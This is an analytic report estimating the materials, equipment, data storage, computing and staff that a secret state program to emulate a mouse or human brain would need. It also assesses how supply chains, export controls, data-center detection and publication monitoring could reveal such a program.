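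The whole human program would use less than 0.2 percent of one year's world osmium supply, spread over ten years. Even if this estimate were a hundred times too low, the program would take only 1 to 2 percent of each year's supply. Laboratories already buy osmium tetroxide in small glass vials for ordinary microscopy, and a state with even a modest platinum or nickel industry could refine what it needed. An analyst watching the osmium market for signs of a human emulation program would almost certainly see none.

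The waste is also modest. Osmium tetroxide is highly toxic and its vapor damages the eyes, so technicians handle it under sealed hoods and neutralize what is left over. The 120 liters of spent stain would fit in one standard oil drum. Rinses, solvents and the plastic resin used to set the tissue would multiply the volume several times, but the total would still be normal for a hospital or university. Staining works well on pieces about a millimeter thick, and a human brain cut into such slabs covers only 1.2 square meters.

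Cutting the brain into sections is different because it takes so many cuts. The robot ZEISS recommends, from the American company RMC Boeckeler, collects up to 1,000 sections a day, each 30 to 50 nanometers thick. If the sections measured two by three millimeters, like those from the human cortex sample, one robot would get through about a quarter of a cubic millimeter of tissue a day. The mouse program would need two robots, and the human program would need about 1,400 to make some five billion cuts.

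Technicians make these cuts with diamond knives, which dull with use. A few specialist firms polish each knife individually. If one edge lasted for 10,000 sections, the human program would go through half a million edges, or about 140 a day. That lifetime is an assumption, and knives can be resharpened, but the order would still far exceed the capacity of such a small trade. A program could avoid knives by using a focused ion beam, which shaves 5 to 20 nanometers from the face of a block inside the microscope, but that method is slower over large areas and would need more microscopes.

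### Who makes the microscopes

ZEISS, which makes the MultiSEM, dominates the supply of multibeam electron microscopes for brain mapping. Two Dutch companies, Delmic and ASML, have also built multibeam instruments, though ASML's are for inspecting chips. ZEISS gives no sales figures in its brochure or on its product page. The number of MultiSEMs in use is probably in the tens, given how few facilities own several high-throughput machines.

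Even the mouse program would stand out as a customer. An order for 20 machines would be ten times what the Allen Institute plans to use in its mouse pilot, and an order for 50 might equal everything ZEISS has installed. A salesperson would almost certainly ask what the machines were for. The buyer could give an innocent answer, since ZEISS also markets the MultiSEM for reverse engineering chips, examining shale from oil fields and studying worn batteries. One of the sample images on its website comes from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made. Any of these uses could explain an order for two or three machines, but an order for 20 would be hard to explain this way.

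Manufacturers could not fill an order for the human program. If ZEISS built a hundred MultiSEMs a year, which is surely more than it does, 19,000 would take 190 years. The cheaper Princeton design starts from a conventional transmission electron microscope, which Japanese, American and European companies make in larger numbers. World production of electron microscopes, including small tabletop models, is probably a few thousand a year, so the 33,000 to 49,000 machines of that design would take up roughly a decade of the world's output. Long before scanning began, universities and chip makers would face longer waits for electron microscopes, and their suppliers would know that the program's orders were the cause.

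The program would still depend on its supplier after buying the machines. Upkeep over three to five years costs about as much as the microscope, so a fleet of 20 would bring the supplier $16 to $27 million a year. ZEISS sells the MultiSEM with user support and what it calls a premium service. Its engineers understand the instrument better than the owner does, and parts such as the electron source wear out. If each machine in the human program needed one visit a year, engineers would make 50 to 100 visits a day. In the mouse program, the same few engineers would return repeatedly and could see which samples were in the holders.

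A rival government that learned of the program could also exploit the plant's dependence on service by pressing the supplier to withdraw its engineers and stop sending parts. That alone would reduce the plant's output. A state that expected this would try to do its own repairs, which would require trained people and a stock of spare parts large enough for the seller to notice.

### Export controls in 2026

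Governments began to control some scanning electron microscopes in 2024, for reasons unrelated to brain scanning. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), created entry 3B903 for machines designed to image chips. The bureau argued that a rival could use them to reverse engineer American chips. Since September 6 of that year, exporters have needed a license to send such a machine anywhere in the world, unless an exception applies.

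The rule hinders buyers in some countries more than others. By default, the Bureau refuses applications for two groups of countries that include China and Russia, and approves those for a group made up mostly of American allies. It decides the rest case by case. Exports to countries with equivalent controls can go without an individual license. A secret program in China would immediately come up against the rule, while one in an allied country might leave no license record.

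A year later, the European Union also added scanning electron microscope equipment to its control list, effective November 15, 2025, according to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025), from the University of Liège's European Studies Unit. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *European Commission Revises Dual Use List* (2025), gives the entry number as 3B503 and reports that the British government planned a similar update for December 16. The European entry matters more here than the American one because ZEISS makes the MultiSEM in Germany.

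The list has since changed again. The German software company AEB explains in *Check your material master* (2026) that the newest version applies from November 20, 2026, and that exporting a listed item from the EU always requires a license. AEB's account of the European Commission's summary of the changes mentions deposition equipment, power switches and ceramic powders but not microscopes, so the 2025 entry appears to be unchanged.

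It is doubtful that the entry covers the microscopes that connectomics laboratories use. The American version applies only to machines that meet every condition on a technical list. One condition is that the stage, which moves the sample, must position it to within 30 nanometers. A ZEISS brochure lists a repeatability of 3 micrometers for the stage of the older MultiSEM, which is a hundred times coarser. If the two measures are comparable, the older MultiSEM falls outside the entry, though the newest model may have a better stage. Because the entry may not apply, the lack of a license application does not prove that a country has not bought any of these microscopes.

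Even when a sale needs no license, it leaves traces in order books, customs declarations, freight records and service visits. The controls add a formal record of the buyer and the stated use, and an official who questions it. That official doesn't need to know anything about emulation. A connectomics program that claimed to be a chip laboratory would attract the scrutiny the Bureau designed the rule to apply, while one that admitted to studying brains would look harmless to an official worried about chips.

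### Light microscopes and machines made at home

Nearly all the purchases described above are for electron microscopy. A program that expanded its tissue and imaged it with light would not need osmium, diamond knives or a MultiSEM. Zanichelli and colleagues note that expansion microscopy requires no specialized equipment beyond a standard confocal microscope. Biology departments and hospitals own thousands of these. Technicians start with slices 50 to 70 micrometers thick and take four or five days to get from fixed tissue to finished images. A human brain cut into slices that thick would cover about 20 square meters, compared with 30,000 for the thinner slices used in electron microscopy.

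The chemicals are ordinary too. The gel is mostly water and a polymer of acrylamide and related compounds, and factories make hundreds of thousands of tons of acrylamide, largely for water treatment. Expanding a human brain could produce 16 cubic meters of gel. Even if a twentieth of that were polymer, the program would need only 800 kilograms over ten years, which would be unlikely to attract attention from customs. American exporters classify goods as EAR99 if they are subject to export rules but not on the control list, and can usually ship them without a license. Standard light microscopes and gel chemicals probably fall into this category.

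Microscope purchases would do little to reveal the mouse program. At LICONN's speed, the program would need about 93 ordinary microscopes, a large order for one institute but a small one for a country's universities combined. With the fastest light-sheet designs, it would need one or two. Research groups often build light-sheet microscopes themselves from catalog lasers, lenses and cameras, so there might be no microscope sale to record.

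Whether a human program could conceal its scanning plant depends on imaging speed. At LICONN's speed, the program would overwhelm the makers of spinning-disk confocal microscopes as thoroughly as the electron microscopy route would overwhelm the makers of electron microscopes. Its hall would be larger than the electron microscopy plant's, and it would use nearly as much power. At a hundred times that speed, the program would need 900 microscopes, which it could buy over several years. A supplier would still notice one customer repeatedly ordering the same fast camera and lens, but none of the equipment would be on a control list, and the building would pass for a hospital.

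The faster plant does not exist yet. Zanichelli and colleagues list tissue distortion, uneven expansion and batch-to-batch variation as unsolved problems at the high expansions needed to image synapses. An analyst can watch the open literature for solutions. If university groups publish a light-sheet pipeline that traces neurons through a whole mouse brain, purchases will be much weaker evidence of a human program from then on.

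A state that makes its own electron microscopes could equip a mouse program without export licenses, customs records or foreign engineers on site. Germany, Japan, the United States and the Netherlands all make advanced electron microscopes, and several Chinese companies now sell scanning models. Twenty to fifty machines would be a good year's output for a domestic company, which could describe them as equipment for the chip industry.

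Making the microscopes domestically would not hide a human program that used electron microscopy. A factory that finished ten microscopes every working day would need more than seven years to make 19,000 and about fifteen to make 38,000. The state would first have to build and staff the factory and find suppliers of pumps, detectors and electron sources, some of them probably abroad. The program would be visible at an industrial site instead of at customs, and there would be more years in which someone might ask why one country needed more electron microscopes than the rest of the world combined.

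## Image data and computing

The program needs storage for its brain images and computers to trace neurons through them and run the finished model. The artificial intelligence industry buys both in enormous quantities, so an analyst can learn much less from an order for them than from an order for electron microscopes.

### The volume of images

At a voxel size of 10 nanometers, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes for each, for a total of 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. They estimate the world's digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes, so one uncompressed brain would fill 15 percent of it. The cubic millimeter of human cortex scanned so far produced 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain at the same rate would produce about 1.6 zettabytes.

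A program would compress its images. *EM-Compressor* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2025) shrank electron microscope images to as little as 1/128 of their original size without much loss of accuracy in later tracing. One neural network reduces each image to a small grid of numbers, and another rebuilds the image from the grid. At that ratio, the images of a human brain would take up about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes), enough to fill about 630,000 30-terabyte hard drives.

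| | Uncompressed, two bytes per voxel | 30 TB drives | Compressed 128-fold | 30 TB drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain, 10 nm | 1 exabyte | 33,000 | 8 petabytes | 260 |
| Mouse brain, 25 nm | 64 petabytes | 2,100 | 0.5 petabytes | 17 |
| Human brain, 10 nm | 2.4 zettabytes | 80 million | 19 exabytes | 630,000 |
| Human brain, 25 nm | 154 exabytes | 5 million | 1.2 exabytes | 40,000 |

The compressed figures may be too high by a factor of two. Li and colleagues' formula gives a compression ratio of 128 only if the original images use one byte per voxel, so images with two bytes per voxel would shrink 256-fold. But they tested the method on only two small blocks of tissue, both from the same human sample, and judged it by tracing neurons within single two-dimensional images. The best earlier method for such images achieved 17-fold compression. At that ratio, images of a human brain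 would take up about 140 exabytes, or 4.7 million drives.

In later work, an overlapping team compressed images further, by up to 1,024 times (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*). Tracing accuracy barely changed between 16-fold and 256-fold compression, and at 512-fold the team's software detected synapses with 93.9 percent accuracy, compared with 94.1 percent on the originals. At 1,024-fold, the rebuilt images were much less similar to the originals, scoring about 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical.

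These tests also measured tracing within single images, while a real program has to follow each axon through tens of thousands of images. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that an axon one millimeter long crosses 50,000 images at 20-nanometer spacing, so an error too rare to show up in a small test could still interrupt the tracing of most long axons. Yang and colleagues also found that their software sometimes fills in cell membranes that are faint or broken in the original images. This often helps, but a program that had deleted the originals could not check which membranes were real.

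Zanichelli and colleagues expect the first whole-brain projects to keep enough raw data to show the contents of each synapse, because nobody knows yet which details an emulation needs. A plant that mounts its sections on wafers could photograph some of them again, but this would take more microscope time. Software that traces the neurons as the images arrive could in principle let the program keep only the wiring, which might fit in a few petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore give a range of 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes for a human connectome. An analyst can't rule out brain scanning just because they see no large purchase of storage.

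A real project would probably store more than the simple formula suggests. For the SYNAPSE collaboration's X-ray scan at 300 nanometers, the formula gives about 90 petabytes per human brain, but the collaboration expects to need on the order of an exabyte, roughly ten times as much. The difference is presumably because it will keep raw measurements and intermediate copies.

### Buying the drives

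World output of hard drives is roughly two zettabytes a year, estimated from sales because drive makers' revenue is easier to find than their total capacity shipped. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Demand Revives HDD* (2026) gives Seagate more than 40 percent of the market. TrendForce's *Seagate Q3 Guidance Tops Estimates, Nearline HDD Capacity Fully Booked Through 2026* (2026) reports that in January Seagate forecast revenue of $2.9 billion for the quarter. At that rate, world sales would be at most $29 billion a year, which at an assumed $15 a terabyte buys a little under two zettabytes.

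Uncompressed images of a human brain would fill more than a year of the world's hard drive output and cost about $36 billion to store. With 128-fold compression, they would fill 1 percent of one year's output and cost about $280 million. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the storage by two to three for backups, which raises the order for the compressed images to between 1.3 and 1.9 million drives, but a program could spread the purchases over ten years of scanning. Horizon Technology, a company that sells drives, reports that Seagate now ships 44-terabyte models in volume, which would cut the number of drives by almost a third.

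Seagate has already sold its 2026 output of the large drives used in data centers, so no one can quietly buy half a million of them from stock. A buyer has to join a queue, and the manufacturer decides which customers to supply first. Most customers in the queue want drives for AI data centers, so an order of this size from a cloud company would be unremarkable, but the same order from an unknown research institute would attract questions.

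Drives matter most for the human program that uses light microscopy. If imaging becomes a hundred times faster, $270 million of microscopes would produce nearly a zettabyte for each color imaged. Without compression, the drives for one color would cost about $15 billion, more than fifty times the price of the microscopes. The compression method from Li and Yang and their colleagues would cut that to about $115 million, but they tested it only on electron images, and each additional color or round of staining would add the same amount of data. So an analyst looking for a light microscopy program would do better to watch its storage than its microscopes.

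The mouse program's compressed images would fit on 260 drives in part of one rack. A national supercomputing center could afford storage for the full exabyte of uncompressed images. Yang and colleagues report that a project to image a whole mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is already handling about 20 petabytes.

### Moving the images

The rate at which images must be transferred determines where the computers can be located. A plant that scanned a human brain in one year would produce about 1.9 × 10²² bits, at two bytes for each of 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. This is about 600 terabits per second, or about 5 terabits per second after 128-fold compression.

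Sending 600 terabits a second to another city would fill dozens of long-distance optical fibers. Moving that much data within one building is much easier. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that networks within Google's data centers have carried 13 petabits a second, more than twenty times as much. Particle physicists at CERN handle a similar problem by filtering their data at the detectors. The computers that compress the images have to receive them uncompressed, so at least those computers would be next to the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that bandwidth would not prevent a one-year scan if the plant compresses its images and does most of its processing in an on-site data center.

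A ten-year scan needs only a tenth of these rates. The compressed images would leave the plant at about half a terabit a second, which one pair of fibers can carry, so the tracing computers could be hundreds of kilometers away. The mouse program would produce 63 gigabits a second over four years, or half a gigabit a second after compression, which is less than some home internet connections carry. A scanning plant for a human brain would probably have a substantial computer hall, but the program would need to put all its computing in one place only if its schedule were very fast.

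Moving the tracing elsewhere would match current practice. Li and colleagues note that laboratories usually image tissue in one facility and trace it in another, often months or years later, so they need a lot of storage in between.

### Tracing the neurons

Google used thousands of its own AI chips to trace neurons and detect synapses in the cubic millimeter of human cortex. The software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

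In Payne's breakdown, aligning and segmenting one mouse brain's images costs $800 million, or $1.6 million per cubic millimeter. If all of that paid for renting AI chips at $2 an hour, each cubic millimeter would take 800,000 chip-hours, or about a thousand chips running for a month, which is broadly consistent with what Google used. By this rough estimate, the whole mouse brain would need about 11,000 chips for four years. If the entire connectome cost only $100 million, as Schons thinks possible, tracing could use no more than about 1,400 chips over the same period.

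For a human brain, the higher estimate implies 11 million chips running for ten years, about half the AI chips now in the world. No state could do that secretly, and probably none could do it at all. A human program therefore has to wait until the computing needed for tracing falls at least a hundredfold, and even a hundredfold drop would leave it needing about 110,000 chips. Such a drop may well happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, puts the yearly gain in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times, which would compound to a hundredfold in ten years. Coarser voxels and better software would reduce the computing needed further.

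Tracing is easy to divide, because a computer can process one block of tissue with little information about the others and join the pieces later. A state could spread the work over several data centers of ordinary size.

### Running the model

A running model can't be divided as freely. By Schons's estimate, the simplest human model would need 20,000 graphics processors, compared with 20 for a mouse model. The human model would have to perform about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second (10 exaFLOP/s) and hold 1 to 3 petabytes in memory.

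The number of processors an emulation needs depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs roughly a thousand trillion low-precision operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Ten thousand H100s could do the arithmetic, but a model that needed 3 petabytes of memory would take 37,500.

Reading that memory fast enough is harder still. Suppose each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses takes 10 bytes, for a total of one petabyte. Most simulations advance in steps of about 0.1 milliseconds and update every neuron and synapse at each step. To run as fast as a living brain, the processors would have to read the whole petabyte 10,000 times a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so 20,000 of them can read 60 petabytes a second, about 170 times too slow.

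Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Human neurons typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second, so the processors would read each synapse a few times a second instead of 10,000. The processors would still have to exchange signals, because a neuron may connect to thousands of others, many of them stored on different chips. Its signals have to reach them all before the simulation can move on. Zanichelli and colleagues add that few existing programs for graphics processors support this style of simulation.

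In one of the largest tests, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, and their model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes the delay mainly to processors waiting for messages from one another. At a hundredth of normal speed, an emulated person would take more than three months to live through one day, which would be of little use to a state that wanted machine intelligence. The problem may worsen before it improves, because every two years over the past two decades, processing speed has tripled while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold.

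Twenty thousand processors is a minimum, because it assumes the simplest neurons and fixed synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider neurons with five compartments each, which could represent some of the computation in a neuron's branches. Emulating a human brain this way would take a cluster close in size to xAI's original 100,000-chip Colossus, and the emulation still could not form new memories. SciTechDaily describes a far more detailed model of a mouse's cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which the Allen Institute and its partners ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes and is one of the world's fastest machines, and a human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as the model.

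Electricity use can be estimated from the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

| | Chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, running the simplest model | 20 | 26 kW |
| Mouse, tracing in four years | 1,400 to 11,000 | 2 to 15 MW |
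| Human, running the simplest model | 20,000 | 26 MW |
| Human, running five-compartment neurons | about 100,000 | 130 MW |
| Human, tracing in ten years, a hundred times cheaper than now | 110,000 | 140 MW |

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The simplest human model would use less than 3 percent of that power.

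A state may not need a new building to run an emulation. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, more than the simplest model of a human brain needs, and the LineShine machine in Shenzhen has already run a simulation of 86 billion neurons. The final stage of an emulation program could look like any other project on a national supercomputer.

### Finding undeclared data centers

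Researchers have studied how to find hidden data centers because governments might agree to limit AI development and would want to catch cheating. The main methods they propose are searching for the buildings from above, monitoring electricity use, and accounting for chips.

Satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, the load of about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Analysts recognize a data center mainly by its cooling equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that large data centers usually have a distinctive heat signature, and that even public satellite images show the power lines that feed industrial plants with similar loads. By the 10-megawatt standard, satellites would find a 26-megawatt site for the human model. They would miss the computers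 that run a mouse model, and could miss those that trace a mouse brain.

Finding a data center is only part of detecting a concealed program, because the world has so many data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts (70 percent confidence), and the 2025 paper on verification mechanisms cites about 500. Both figures come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, so neither confirms the other. The study predates most of the AI boom and counts only buildings that their owners describe as data centers.

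Electricity records are less conclusive for a state that controls its own grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes looking for large loads on and off the grid, but acknowledges that a state may be able to generate power covertly, because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. More efficient chips would make both this method and satellite searches less effective. If power per unit of computing keeps falling at the current rate, the power needed for the simplest human model would drop from 26 megawatts to about 10 in two years. The drop would probably take longer, because the model depends on memory and connections, which improve more slowly than arithmetic.

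Chip accounting starts with the makers, because only a few companies produce advanced AI chips and they know their customers. Inspectors would collect several years of sales records and look for chips that nobody can locate. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, using public information, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. The 4.5 million chips without a known owner are 225 times as many as the simplest human model needs. An intelligence service has better sources, but the chips for such a model would be only a tenth of a percent of the world's supply.

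Other proposals focus on the suppliers of data center components other than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that many of these components are specialized, so their makers' records could reveal a hidden site, and recommends combining such records with infrared images and inspections. The paper acknowledges that all checks on AI chips would fail if a state could spread its computing over thousands of consumer devices. That might conceivably work for tracing neurons, but not for running an emulation, because the processors have to exchange signals constantly over very fast connections.

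The best time to find a hidden site depends on its disguise. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites and supplier records would probably reveal an underwater data center during construction, but a finished one would be much harder to detect. A data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would show few signs of its purpose during construction, because its equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments. Once finished, it might be easier to find than an underwater one. None of these papers tests its methods against a government trying to hide something, so the detection thresholds are informed judgments rather than measured success rates.

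### How much the AI boom hides

The AI boom has made an emulation program's data center easier to hide. A 26-megawatt site would have been large ten years ago and is now small. It would use the same chips, drives and cooling equipment as an AI company's data center, and the builders of such sites rarely know what the owner will run on them. A country with dozens of AI data centers could add one without raising questions, but in a country with two or three, rival intelligence services would know each one.

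The boom has also made data centers one of the most closely watched kinds of building. Governments count chips and study construction sites to learn what their competitors' AI companies can train. A cluster of 100,000 chips that no known AI company uses would worry a rival government, which would probably suspect a secret AI program and investigate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a major AI company would arouse suspicion if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A neuroscience institute that reported spending that much on computing would be harder to believe.

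No one currently has the right to inspect such a site, because governments have not adopted any agreement of the kind these papers describe. Under such an agreement, inspectors might ask what every large cluster was running. An emulation program posing as an AI company would then have to explain what it was computing, because the inspectors would be looking for AI companies.

This camouflage would do little for the human electron microscopy program, because its scanning plant would be too conspicuous to hide. It would help a light microscopy program far more, because the scanning plant could pass for a hospital and nearly all the large purchases would be ordinary computing equipment. The engineers running the machines would still know that the work was not AI training, because images of brain tissue look nothing like the text and computer code that AI companies train their models on.

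## Scientists, technicians and proofreaders

The staff would see what they were working on, whatever cover story the state gave for its buildings. The scientists and technicians who prepare and image brain tissue have rare skills, and colleagues abroad may notice if they stop publishing. Proofreaders need far less training, but a program could need thousands for a mouse brain and millions for a human one.

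### A small and open field

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that in a field with fewer than 500 core researchers, and probably no more than 5,000 with neighboring specialties, one person's presence or absence can change the course of the work. More than 45 experts, equal to almost a tenth of the core group, contributed to their report from places as far apart as MIT and Fudan University in Shanghai. Specialists in a field this small review one another's papers, hire one another's students and meet at the same few conferences. Those who trained abroad have former supervisors and labmates there.

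They also share the work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the proofreading of FlyWire's map. Many fly laboratories began with the neurons that interested them, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from citizen scientists around the world. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a newer map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. Its proofreaders also included volunteers, along with teams from two outside organizations, SixEleven and Aelysia.

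MICrONS, the American consortium that imaged a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, publishes its map with proofreaders' corrections and updates it every quarter. By September 16, 2024, the proofreaders had made 1,046,656 edits, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, and the released version contains all of them.

A connectomics laboratory that joined a secret program would have to drop out of its shared projects, leaving its partners with unfinished work and a reason to ask why. Groups that record living brains would have much less of this problem. Experts who spoke privately to Zanichelli and colleagues guessed that less than 5 percent of existing recordings are public, so a group that kept its recordings private would look normal, unlike a connectomics group that stopped releasing maps.

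### How many proofreaders

The usual figure of 40 hours to proofread a mouse neuron comes from an estimate for one pyramidal cell in the cortex. At that rate, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million person-years of 2,000 hours each.

This is probably too high, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few branches. But the 40 hours cover only the part of the axon near the cell body, and many pyramidal cells send long branches to other regions.

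Two rough checks suggest the figure is not wildly wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2019 project that took 4,000 person-hours to map a block of mouse cortex measuring 90 by 90 by 60 micrometers. At that pace, a whole mouse brain would take about 2 million person-years. Wellcome's proofreading budget of $7 to $21 billion would buy between 350,000 and 1 million person-years at $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. Even the lowest estimate would require 35,000 people working for ten years.

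Software has already cut the labor of mapping small brains. Tracing a fly neuron mostly by hand took 11.2 hours in 2018. FlyWire's proofreaders needed 19 minutes per neuron and finished the central brain in 33 person-years. The male fly map took 29 expert proofreaders three years, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* confirms the press figure of 44 person-years. The proofreaders for a secret fly program could all work in one large office.

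For mice, the most important claim is the 84-fold gain in proofreading speed that Zanichelli and colleagues report for Google's PATHFINDER. Dividing 1.4 million person-years by 84 leaves about 17,000. But Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour, which works out at only 3,700 person-years for a mouse brain. If both figures describe the same test, Google was comparing its software with an earlier rate of 800 cubic micrometers an hour, which implies about 310,000 person-years for the whole brain, not 1.4 million. The 3,700 figure is therefore probably the better reading of the claim. It is also a best case, because the test used high-quality images of a single piece of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the gain still has to be confirmed on other datasets.

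| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years at 40 hours a neuron | 1.4 million | 1.7 billion |
| Person-years after an 84-fold gain | 17,000 | 20 million |
| Person-years at PATHFINDER's reported speed | 3,700 | 9 million |
| Full-time proofreaders, if they keep pace with the scan | 900 to 4,200 for 4 years | 0.9 to 2 million for 10 years |
| Time for each neuron with a staff of 1,000 | 7 minutes | less than 1 second |

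Even with PATHFINDER, a mouse program would need about as many proofreaders as a university has staff. A government could hire that many and compartmentalize the work, telling each person only what their task requires. Proofreading suits this because each person sees one small block of tissue at a time. But anyone trained to trace neurons knows that the images show a brain. A few thousand people would therefore know that their government was mapping brains on a large scale, though perhaps not why, and each of them would slightly raise the chance of a leak.

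The human program could not use proofreaders in this way. Even with PATHFINDER it would need up to 2 million, about as many as serve in the Chinese armed forces. A more plausible staff of 1,000, working for ten years, could give each neuron 0.84 seconds of attention. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues report in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (2026) that MICrONS proofreaders took an average of 43 minutes, including training, to find, check and make a single cut between two wrongly joined cells. At that rate, the staff of 1,000 could make one cut for every 3,000 neurons. Schons reaches a similar conclusion from cost. He calculates that for a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron must fall to one cent, which would pay a $10-an-hour proofreader for 3.6 seconds.

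A program might save labor by settling for an unfinished map. In FlyWire's map, one of the best there is, only 44.7 percent of synapses join two fully proofread cells, according to Martinez and colleagues. Earlier analysis suggested that further work would strengthen known pathways rather than reveal new ones. Martinez and colleagues also estimated that a map of a zebrafish's spinal cord, after 5,300 hours and 50,000 edits, was at least 85 percent of the way to the point where it would stop changing much, judging by overall measures of the network such as how tightly its cells cluster. Nobody knows whether gaps that are acceptable in a study of the whole network would also be acceptable in an emulation. If they were, a program might halve its labor, or do somewhat better, but a program to emulate a human brain needs to cut it at least nine-hundredfold even after PATHFINDER.

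### Automation in 2026

AI systems improved quickly at proofreading between late 2025 and late 2026. Benchmarks score them separately on split errors, where the tracing software has broken up a neuron, and merge errors, where it has fused neurons together. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tested language models on pictures of reconstructed cells. The models did surprisingly well at deciding which pieces belonged together but struggled to spot fused neurons.

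In June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues published 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on tissue from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies in *ConnectomeBench2*. A single model they trained on these decisions matched human accuracy at both repairing split errors and recognizing merge errors. After a merge error is recognized, someone still has to decide where to cut, and the 43 minutes that Martinez and colleagues report include that step.

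Three months later, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same collection. Each model was given raw electron microscope images with one or two segments tinted, and asked whether two segments belonged to the same neuron or whether one segment was a single cell. Guessing would score 50 percent. Two leading commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored between 57 and 73 percent, and no higher than 76 percent after seeing four worked examples. Freely available models, after further training on the experts' decisions, reached 95 percent on split errors and 91 percent on merge errors, about as good as a network built for the purpose.

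Results on unfamiliar tissue matter more for a secret human program. When Li and colleagues trained models only on mouse and fly examples and tested them on human tissue, the best model reached 77 percent on merge errors, and the best purpose-built network reached 67 percent. Human examples are also scarce. The public collection's full test set has 60 merge cases from human tissue and about 22,000 from mice. A program scanning a human brain would need its own expert proofreaders to make training examples.

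The number of decisions also raises the accuracy that a program to map a human brain would need. MICrONS proofreaders made a million edits in one cubic millimeter and have finished only a small fraction of its neurons. At the same density, a human brain would need more than a trillion edits. A system that got 9 percent of them wrong would leave about 100 billion errors in the map, and people could check only a tiny share of those.

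Partial automation is already useful for smaller brains. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained software on human corrections to the male fly map. They estimate that it could have delivered 90 percent of the benefit of one proofreading procedure with 20 percent of the effort. The software also joined stray fragments automatically, work that would have taken people about four years, or roughly a tenth of the whole project's labor.

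In a pilot on about 0.01 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus, E11 Bio's protein barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single color did. But the team delivered the barcodes with viruses, and only living neurons can make the proteins. A human program that relied on barcodes would have to infect a living person's whole brain with engineered viruses and then scan that brain after death. The doctors and nurses involved would have strong reasons to object, and so might the proofreaders if they found out.

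For now, a program could scan a human brain but could not finish the map. A state might start scanning anyway, expecting software to catch up, so poor automation does not prove that no program exists. Analysts can use public benchmarks to see when software is close to removing this obstacle. The most relevant measure is a model's accuracy on human tissue from a laboratory whose images it was not trained on. Once that accuracy is close to perfect, a human program would need hundreds of proofreaders instead of a million.

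### When scientists stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred from a lack of published papers that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. The same method looks well suited to detecting a secret emulation program. A few analysts can check a list of 5,000 scientists every year, using search software to compare each scientist's papers, conference talks and shared datasets with those of earlier years.

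Scientists in this field often publish little for ordinary reasons. The team that recorded and scanned the zebrafish larva began its project in 2019, released its main brain recordings in March 2025, and expected to finish the wiring map only in 2026. Five years without a major result is normal for work like this. Groups also lose funding. In early 2025, a $33 million Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus appeared to suffer from changes in US National Institutes of Health priorities, although the technical work seems to have continued. An observer who looked only at papers could mistake the effects of a canceled grant for secret recruitment.

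Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 5,000 scientists and one in ten leaves each year to retire, join a company or change subject. That would be 500 departures a year, and a program that recruited 100 people would hardly change the worldwide count. But if all 100 came from a country with 300 such specialists, a third of that country's field would have stopped publishing within a year or two. An analyst should therefore compare countries and institutions, and pay most attention when people with complementary skills, such as tissue preparation, microscopy and neuron tracing, stop publishing together.

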